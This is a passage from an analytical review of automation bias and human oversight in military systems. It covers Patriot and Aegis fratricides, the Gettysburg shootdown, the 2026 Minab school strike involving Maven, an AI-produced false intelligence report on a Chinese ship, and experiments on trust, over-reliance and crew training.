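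His choice of cases also limits what he can prove. The waterfall model was the usual way to develop American military software, so it presumably also produced many systems that never had a serious accident. To show that the model makes accidents more likely, he would need to compare accident rates between systems developed in different ways. His contrasting case is flight-planning software that an Air Force team repaired within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Close contact with users clearly helped there, but the software did not have to distinguish friends from enemies.

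Ding explains well why crews inherited such difficult jobs, and he corrects inquiries that examine only what happened in the control room. His evidence does not establish that software acquisition mattered more than training or firing doctrine, and acquisition probably did not matter more in the Tornado case.

### Later shootdowns

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, but nobody died. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* after strikes in Yemen, and the ships had spent several hours defending themselves against drones and missiles.

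The operators in the *Gettysburg*'s combat centre changed shift while the jets were on their way back. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. They saw the jets as unknown contacts, although investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, a data link for sharing tracks also kept dropping out.

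In its public summary, quoted by Janes, the Navy emphasises human causes: too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. The full investigation, described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), also found a long pattern of equipment failures.

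As in the Tornado case, operators lost an important means of recognising friendly aircraft. On the *Gettysburg*, one group of operators apparently knew about the fault and the next did not, so a better handover might have prevented the accident. These findings are good evidence about how a crew copes with failing identification equipment, but weaker evidence about automation bias, because the reported problem was missing information more than wrong advice.

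The 2026 war with Iran adds even less evidence. On 2 March three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Ryan, in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, quotes US Central Command as saying that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down all three after misidentifying them. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that Congressional Research Service figures still listed the losses as friendly fire in September. None of this establishes that automation played a part, so the case is not yet evidence for or against any theory of brittle automation.

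### The errors that crews caught

An accident investigation begins after a crew has failed to catch an error. If a Patriot operator notices that a "missile" is really a friendly jet and stops the engagement, there is usually no board of inquiry. The near misses of 1991 are known only from anecdotes.

Without those cases, nobody can calculate what share of the machine's mistakes crews catch. The accident reports on the two fratricides of 2003 are consistent with crews having caught two other errors or 198 others. If they caught two, they stopped half of the errors, and the Army would have much to gain from better training and displays. If they caught 198, they stopped 99 per cent, and the more urgent problem would be software that made so many mistakes.

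The causes of these accidents are also hard to rank. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and a short delay in firing probably would have too. Since correcting either might have been enough, it makes little sense to call one the real cause. Investigators also choose how far back to look, and the *Vincennes* inquiry never mentions RCA. Ding observes that military boards usually consist of operators who prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials.

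Witnesses can also be sincerely wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public account, that the airliner was diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour, with the inquiry's later finding that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. Without the Aegis tapes, the crew's mistaken account might have remained the official one.

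Studying only fratricides can also obscure the fact that soldiers can die when a battery does not fire, as they did in the Dhahran attack. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. The rule did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot had to defend.

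## How do AI tools for intelligence, planning and targeting fail in use?

AI tools for intelligence, planning and targeting summarise information, rank options and propose targets, but a person still has to act on the result. The staffs who use them often have hours or days, whereas the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute at most to judge one track. A proposed target also passes through several people before anyone fires. Each person tends to see the previous person's product and not the evidence behind it, so a wrong claim can reach the commander looking as if several colleagues have confirmed it. Mistakes can therefore get through even though the extra time and people ought to make them easier to catch.

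The main American tool of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's Claude, a language model inside Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The United States used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

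### From an old record to a strike

On the first day of that war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies largely on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon had not published the findings as of 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

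The error began in a database, where US intelligence had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier, when it was part of a military compound. Between 2013 and 2016, a wall went up separating the school from the compound, and by 2018 commercial satellite images showed painted walls and a football pitch. The school had its own website. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a tool that was not linked to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input.

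US Central Command, which carried out the attack, loaded the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Staff used to need hours to prepare such a list and work out how each target served the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of that took minutes. Neither task involves checking whether a building is still in military use, so a site wrongly listed as a naval headquarters could still look like an excellent first-day target.

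There were later chances to catch the error. Commanders can order target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder quotes a former senior intelligence official who thought it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab site. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people also review each target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. A reviewer with only out-of-date information would have seen nothing odd and had little reason to ask for the comparison.

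A civilian-harm team might have mapped who lived and worked around the Minab site. The Pentagon had built up such teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no team member reviewed the site.

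| Stage | What could have exposed the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | New satellite images, or the analyst's 2019 note | Nobody changed the classification |
| Target list | A check on the age of the intelligence | Maven recommended the site for the first day |
| Review before the strike | Vetting, or a civilian-harm review | No civilian-harm review; vetting unclear |
| Approval | A recent image or an internet search | The strike went ahead |

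The safety of a chain with this many stages depends on whether the people in it check different things. Suppose each of three reviewers would catch 70 per cent of bad records. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, of bad records will get past all three. If they all work from the same file and miss the same problems, 30 per cent will. If the file contains no sign of the error, all three will miss it.

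### What part did Maven play at Minab?

The evidence for out-of-date data is strong. The changes to the site are visible in commercially available satellite images, and sources have told several news organisations that US records did not reflect them. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that a United Nations mission found the school was "the intended point of impact". The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard cruise missile base.

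Maven's role is much less certain. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

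Former officials had told Albergotti in March that people were to blame, because they compiled the target lists and missed public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) holds the institution responsible. She cites earlier American strikes that the military itself called tragic mistakes, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

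These accounts are right that the mistake existed before Maven used the record, but they do not settle whether Maven made people less likely to find it. To answer that, investigators would have to disclose how Maven ranked the site, whether Claude assessed it, whether the display showed how old the intelligence was, and whether anyone opened a recent image. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that public reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose to attack a school. Cooper says people kept the final decision. That may well be true, but the nurses and pilots in the experiments also made the final decisions, and wrong advice still affected them.

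The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". It is unclear whether these alerts were in Maven or in other software. Adding a warning might have saved the school if staff had none, but if they ignored warnings because they were in a hurry, they might have ignored another one too.

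The changes since the strike mostly add checks. Palantir built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. Bloomberg reported wider changes at Central Command in September, according to 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, which relays a Russian news agency's account. These changes include dozens of adjustments to Maven, new public data on where civilians are, and AI checks on what a building is used for. Some defence officials and experts privately warned that a similar strike was still quite likely.

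Such checks could plausibly have caught this error, because the school was easy to find in public sources. They would be less likely to find a clinic with no website or a family that moved in last week. A person familiar with Palantir's new function says it has already caught some anomalies, but it is hard to judge how well the function works without knowing how many it missed. Staff who expected Maven to flag stale data before it had this function have more reason to expect it now, and may treat a target without a flag as one that somebody has cleared.

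### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September CNN reported that the claim was false and had come from a chatbot. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that Central Command did not immediately comment.

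According to the fullest retelling, Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found out how the analyst had produced it.

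The second use of AI, which put the chatbot's answer into the standard format, may have done as much damage as the first, because it made the original mistake harder to see even if it added no new one. A careful reader who saw the answer on a chatbot's screen might have asked where it came from. In the standard format, it looked like the work of a trained analyst who had weighed the sources, and readers had learned to trust documents in that format.

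It isn't known why the chatbot got the cargo wrong. It may have invented a detail, misread an ambiguous entry, or correctly repeated something false in the signals intelligence. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. It also isn't known why officials looked again. They may have been doing a routine check before a risky operation, or one of them may have been suspicious. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* cites intelligence experts who say the US government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

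Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term may fit the analyst, if the manifest contradicted the chatbot and the analyst could see that. It is doubtful that it fits the officers who received the report, because they may have had no contrary evidence and may not have known that a machine was involved. Keating also quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, who says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

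The ship and the school needed different checks. If a chatbot has invented a claim, anyone who checks its sources can discover that the claim is not there. That check would not have saved the school, because Maven had accurately copied a database entry that was itself wrong. Somebody had to compare the entry with a recent picture or another independent source. A rule that staff must trace every AI output to its source would therefore be useful against invented information but nearly useless against stale information.

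The officials who stopped the boarding also had an advantage over those who reviewed the Minab site. They were considering a single operation that obviously risked conflict with China, and it probably got far more attention than any one of the 1,000 targets American forces struck on the first day of the war.

### When the target is a person

Checking whether a person belongs to an armed group is much harder than checking a building's use against a photograph, and software that correctly detects someone can still contribute to a wrong decision about who they are. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor says he and the two friends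 who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged what it was.

Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly marked people as suspected militants. *+972 Magazine* described it in April 2024 after interviewing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza at its peak, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating recounts that they described their role as a "rubber stamp", even though the system was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. That would be up to 3,700 of the 37,000 people, although the army did not attack everyone on the list.

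The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the requirements of international law.

The two sides disagree about both what the software does and how people used it. Even if analysts were required to examine each target independently, they may not have had time to do so. Accounts from six officers are too few to establish how common the 20-second reviews were. Records of the system's output, how long each reviewer spent and how many names they rejected would resolve most of the disagreement, but outsiders do not have them.

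If the officers' account is right, the pressure to review names quickly came as much from how soon commanders wanted targets as from the length of the list. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes a name, it would take about 12,300 hours, or a little over 12 weeks' work for 25 people, which an army could manage if it were willing to wait.

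### Experiments on AI-assisted planning

The evidence for these tools is better than their worst failures might suggest. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, worked on simulated combat problems alongside software developers. In the third experiment, with American, British and Canadian personnel, people took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48 per cent of those plans were judged viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of the plans from the best software met the same standard.

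This is a large difference, and even a planner who distrusts AI on principle should take it seriously. But the Air Force did the evaluation itself, and it wants the programme to succeed. The 97 per cent figure is for the best software, which makes it too favourable if nobody could have known beforehand which software would do best. Scores like these are most persuasive when the judges are independent and do not know which plans came from a machine.

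After an earlier DASH experiment, Major General Robert Claude gave a less favourable report. The software had produced more plans than people did, and in seconds, but he said that the plans might not all be viable and that people would still have to check them. The tools may have improved between the two experiments, or the tasks and scoring may have differed.

At a score of 97 per cent, about three of every 100 plans the software offers are bad, and staff still have to find them, although they look as finished as the others. Staff who wrote a bad plan themselves would at least know where they had been unsure. The experiments also tested a different part of the job from the one that went wrong at Minab. Software that chooses well among aircraft and weapons can still produce a valid plan for attacking a building that stopped being a naval facility ten years ago.

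### Does speed free people to think, or reduce them to approving?

Supporters say that machines can do the searching and sorting while people concentrate on judgement. Cooper says that AI helped his staff get through vast amounts of data quickly. Critics reply that commanders will use the time saved to strike more targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month in Iran. Former officials told him that the people using the systems may be unable to keep up. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

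Both outcomes are possible with the same software. As with the two invented systems compared earlier, the result depends on how many errors the machine makes and how many of them people catch, but here the number of targets can change too. Suppose that a staff working by hand approves 200 targets, of which 2 per cent are wrong, and catches three-quarters of the errors. A new tool halves the share of wrong targets. The command can use it to strike five times as many targets, with less time to review each, or it can keep to 200 and review them more thoroughly. With invented catch rates, the results would be:

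| | Targets | Share wrong | Errors caught | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 200 | 2% | 75% | 1 |
| With the tool, more targets | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |
| With the tool, more review | 200 | 1% | 90% | 0.2 |

The second row has five times as many wrong strikes as the first, although the tool is more accurate. The error rate per strike is one in 200 in both rows, so a commander who watched only that rate would think nothing had changed.

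In Iran, the Pentagon apparently chose something like the second row. The Los Angeles Times' sources say that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to choose targets, and the Pentagon had already cut the staff who specialised in civilian harm. This is strong evidence against the claim that saved time will automatically go to judgement. It does not show that Maven was the cause. A command with the same deadline and the same old database but no AI might have reviewed its targets just as badly, though it might not have been able to prepare as many for the first day.

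Strike totals are also a poor measure of how long anyone spent reviewing each target. American analysts had compiled lists of fixed sites in Iran over decades, so dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets does not give the time for each review. Analysts had years to review the site in Minab, which suggests that more time alone would not have been enough.

Comparing wars or periods has similar difficulties. American forces introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm there, and reports that harm increased. This is a fair challenge to claims that AI has made strikes safer, but the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, and other changes in the campaign could have affected the result.

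Better evidence would have to come from inside the commands. Maven or a similar system could record how long each reviewer spent on each proposed target, which sources they opened and whether they rejected it. Armed forces could then see whether reviews became shorter or shallower as the number of targets rose. A low rejection rate would not prove that review had become a formality, because a very good list contains little to reject. To tell a good list from a careless review, a command would need to run an exercise in which it adds targets it knows to be wrong, including out-of-date sites and invented claims, and counts how many the staff remove. It could run the exercise with and without the AI tool, first with the usual number of targets and then with several times as many. If staff with the tool caught more of the planted errors at the usual number, the tool would have freed them to use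 their judgement. If that advantage disappeared as the list grew, the command would also know roughly how many targets its staff could review properly in a day.

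## Do military personnel trust automation too much, and does training change that?

Over-reliance means following a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Under-use, which researchers often call algorithm aversion, means rejecting the machine's advice when it would have helped. A missile crew may shoot down an airliner if it relies on its software too much, or let a missile through if it ignores the software. A command could use an exercise with planted errors to measure how often its staff accept bad targets, but it would also need to count the good ones they reject.

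Training that makes crews accept fewer of an automated system's errors can also make them reject more of its correct outputs. Suppose that software labels 1,000 tracks, 900 of them correctly, and that a crew accepts 855 of the correct labels and 50 of the wrong ones. One training course makes the crew suspicious of every label, so they accept only 35 wrong labels but also only 720 correct ones. Another course teaches them to recognise the conditions in which the software goes wrong, so they accept 35 wrong labels and still accept 855 correct ones.

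| | Right labels rejected | Wrong labels accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| After the course in general suspicion | 180 | 35 | 215 |
| After the course in recognising errors | 45 | 35 | 80 |

Both courses reduce over-reliance by the same amount, but the first more than doubles the number of mistakes. A study that measures only how often people follow wrong advice could not show this difference.

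### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The AI or analyst was described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

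Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They think people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more also know its limits.

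These rates look low partly because people had little reason to change an answer that matched the advice. If half the advice was right, as the design implies, it differed from participants' answers about half the time, however good they were at the task. A rate of 25 per cent could therefore mean that people changed their answer in as many as half of the cases where the AI's advice differed from it.

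The rates also combine changes that corrected a mistake with changes that introduced one, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean over-reliance. An additional analysis separated the two. Among people who had done poorly in practice, corrections rose from about half of these changes to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased. This is better evidence that knowledge helps people decide when to follow a machine. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is less certain because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

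All the participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently, but a later experiment with cadets suggests they might.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent.

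Those percentages are low because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Using only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, so the cadets were still less than half as likely to be misled.

Kahn and her co-authors also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that under-use was much more common than over-reliance, but their counts do not support this. The cadets had 1,180 easier rounds in total and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet. If half the advice was correct, about 258 of these rounds had correct advice, and the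 researchers counted 229 of them as rejections. But cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. At that rate, they would have disagreed with correct advice only about 59 times. Most of the 229 "rejections" were probably rounds in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change.

The finding on over-reliance is stronger, but it is weak evidence that military training caused the difference. The public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. The public got only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so they had less reason to stick to their answers. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but could not adjust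 for every difference between cadets and civilians, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

Cadets paid more attention than the public to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still undergoing testing. For the public, the rates were almost identical. In this experiment, the adviser described as tested was no more likely to be right. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but it could mislead a crew whose software passed tests that left out the conditions they now face.

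### What officers say they trust

Stated trust is a poor predictor of whether people follow a machine's advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust in AI was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice much less often. Attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who would be misled. Cadets were more likely than the public to think AI exciting and useful, but less likely to think it more accurate than people.

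Senior officers also distinguish between uses of AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system in an imagined war against a major power and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied details such as casualties, regulations, and the system's purpose, precision and degree of human control to estimate how each affected trust.

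Precision had one of the clearest effects on trust, which averaged 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with moderate precision, a difference of less than half a point on the original five-point scale. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control and international rules applied. An earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members generally questioned the merits of human-machine teaming in such a war. Neither finding suggests that American officers are uncritically enthusiastic.

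The survey is useful evidence of what would make officers willing to adopt AI, but much weaker evidence of how they would use it, because each description stated how precise the system was and how the operation turned out. An officer deciding whether to approve a target knows neither, so he may prefer precise systems and still fail to notice that the one he is using has become imprecise.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to testing a real decision. Its two experiments used a replica of a military AI targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

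This seems to contradict the Israeli officers who said they approved names from Lavender in about 20 seconds. Both accounts could be accurate, because the same officer might hesitate over an AI recommendation in a study and approve it quickly during a war. People in an experiment have no commander waiting for more targets, and they know researchers will examine their answers.

The aversion also may not have been a mistake. If a strike is likely to kill many civilians, demanding more evidence than a machine's recommendation may be good judgement. Explanations would improve decisions if they led people to accept more of the sound recommendations, but not if they made people accept every recommendation more readily. Researchers can't tell which happened unless they know which recommendations were sound.

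The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in daily use on the F-16 fighter, takes control and pulls the aircraft up when it calculates that a crash is imminent. Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots for a field study published in 2017. Most pilots trusted the system, largely because it had saved lives, but remained somewhat sceptical of it. The researchers also found that a display cue showing that the system was about to act could change how pilots flew, an effect that a questionnaire about trust alone might have missed.

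These pilots could judge their system more easily than a Patriot crew could. When the system saves an aircraft, other pilots soon hear about it, and pilots can usually tell whether the ground was really close. A missile crew may go years without an engagement, and so without learning whether their software would have been right.

### When a machine apologises

People who lose trust in a machine after it makes a mistake may then ignore its good advice, so some researchers have tested ways to restore trust. Esther Kox and colleagues did this in 2021 with a game resembling a military shooter. A software agent that was supposed to warn players of danger failed to detect an approaching enemy. Afterwards it offered an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret, and recovered more when it also gave an explanation.

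In a less encouraging 2022 study by Claire Textor and colleagues, an artificial teammate broke ethical rules during a team task and then either apologised or denied wrongdoing. Participants said in focus groups afterwards that neither response had repaired their trust, although they might still trust the teammate to do its job. The two experiments' results may differ because people forgive a machine more easily for missing something than for recommending something they think is wrong. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in their tasks and in how they measured trust.

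Restoring trust is useful only if the machine is reliable enough to justify it. Soldiers cannot learn from an apology whether the detector will miss the next enemy. If the fault remains, those who accept the apology are in more danger than those who stay suspicious. An explanation could be more useful if it identified the conditions that caused the failure, such as smoke or a particular kind of wall, because soldiers would then know when to search for themselves. But in the Fort Sill experiment described earlier, explaining a detector's mistakes increased trust even when that trust was unwarranted. A better measure than recovered trust would be whether people afterwards accepted more correct advice without accepting more incorrect advice.

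### Training people to expect failures

Hawley thinks a poorly trained crew in effect makes a semi-automatic weapon fully automatic, which implies that training is part of the weapon's control system. Hawley and Mares describe what that training might involve in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (2007), which they wrote after General Vane complained of Patriot crews' "absolute trust in automation".

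Hawley and Mares divide training into two stages. In the first, crews practise ordinary air battles until they can operate the equipment and follow procedures reliably. In the second, they face confusing situations and surprises they haven't been briefed on, and have to recognise when a routine response no longer fits. Instructors then explain what the crew got wrong and why. Hawley and Mares warn that an exercise loses its value after about three uses with the same people, who start to recognise it and play to win.

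A laboratory experiment supports exposing people to automation failures during training. In 2008 Jennifer Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. But when the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, some people who had experienced failures in training still followed it. This fits the earlier evidence that wrong advice can mislead people even when they check it.

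Choosing how many failures to include in training exercises is difficult. If software mislabels one track in 200 and an exercise contains 50 tracks, a crew will see one error every four exercises on average. Crews would learn very slowly from so few errors, so instructors have to add more. If they add too many, the crew may conclude that the software is usually wrong. Hawley and Mares describe the aim as a course between "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust". One solution is to tell crews the real error rate and use the exercises to teach them what the errors look like.

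Crews can also wrongly conclude from surprises that they have now seen every kind. A crew that trains only on the errors of 2003 might become very good at recognising a Tornado mislabelled as a missile and still miss a new kind of error. Hawley and Mares therefore want instructors to present past failures as examples of a wider class.

The Army unit that tried out the upgraded Patriot software retrained from late 2005 to the summer of 2006. It completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley and Mares wrote their guide in response. They do not compare crews trained in the way they recommend with other crews, so the guide is a reasoned proposal whose effect on mistaken engagements has not been tested.

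One obstacle was the short time allowed for training. A Patriot battalion praised for its training programme expected soldiers to reach its basic crew standard within 180 days of arrival and its highest within 270. People in the air-defence community called the basic standard a "learner's permit". Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit experience before it fully certified a Patriot tactical control officer, and American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months.

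Hawley and Mares also cite a rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert. Eight hours a day for those 270 days would total only 2,160. But the rule also counts earlier schooling, and nobody has shown that 5,000 hours is the right figure for Patriot. Elsewhere they argue that training should last until people reach the required standard, which is a better rule than any fixed number of hours. The Israeli comparison also lacks the most important figures, which are how often Israeli and American crews catch the same errors.

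Crew members need teamwork as well as individual skill. Hawley and Mares recommend the kind of training airlines use to teach crew members to share information, question one another and divide the work. They cite US Army research that found it improved the performance of helicopter and aircraft crews. Such training might have helped on the *Gettysburg*, where investigators criticised the lack of forceful backup. It may not help if everyone in a station sees the same wrong label and has no other source of information.

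Recent plans for AI make these demands harder to meet. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, examines the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI for combat tasks. It notes that members of a good small unit can recognise one another in the dark by silhouette and gait, and that good staffs learn their commander's style over time. Soldiers would need similar familiarity with a machine to know when it was behaving oddly. A software update can make some of that knowledge obsolete, and soldiers may then have to relearn how the machine behaves while keeping up their other training.

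### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues that an organisation can build over-reliance into its procedures. The study, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, which has similar automatic modes.

Patriot crews learned in training to trust the system, and Army guidance from 2002 reinforced that trust by making automatic engagement the default mode. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification equipment might be faulty and told crews to have aircraft look at an unidentified contact. The CSET paper concludes that the Army favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy favoured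 people's.

Some of their own evidence makes the contrast less clear. The same Navy manual told crews that if time was short and a contact gave no correct identification reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Reasoning close to this contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The two systems also differ more than the comparison suggests. An Aegis crew can switch on automatic identification functions separately and limit automatic identification queries to a chosen area. These controls give crews some of the points of influence that Hawley found missing in Patriot, so the equipment may explain part of the difference.

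The CSET study uses USS *Vincennes* to show that a bias towards human judgement also has risks. According to the study, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew reported something else. But the official investigation found that Aegis had not identified the aircraft's type. The case is poor evidence of algorithm aversion because the crew misreported data rather than rejecting a machine's advice.

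After *Vincennes*, the Navy spent more than ten years studying how crews make decisions. Hawley and Mares report its conclusion that operators with marginal skills cannot develop the situation awareness they need, however sophisticated their equipment. The Navy decided to train whole teams and to teach them to adapt to unfamiliar situations. Any Navy advantage may therefore owe as much to better training as to a preference for human decisions. The Navy's approach did not prevent the *Gettysburg* from shooting down one of the Navy's own jets a month after the CSET study appeared.

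The two services' different missions could explain some of the contrast. A Patriot crew defending against ballistic missiles has very little time to decide, and the Army's guidance gave this as a reason for automation. A cruiser's crew tracking a slow, unidentified aircraft may have time to radio it or send a fighter to look. But ships must also defend themselves against fast missiles, and Aegis has an automatic mode for them. A fair comparison would give Army and Navy crews the same simulated contacts and the same time to decide. If the Navy crews still caught more errors, time pressure could not be the reason.

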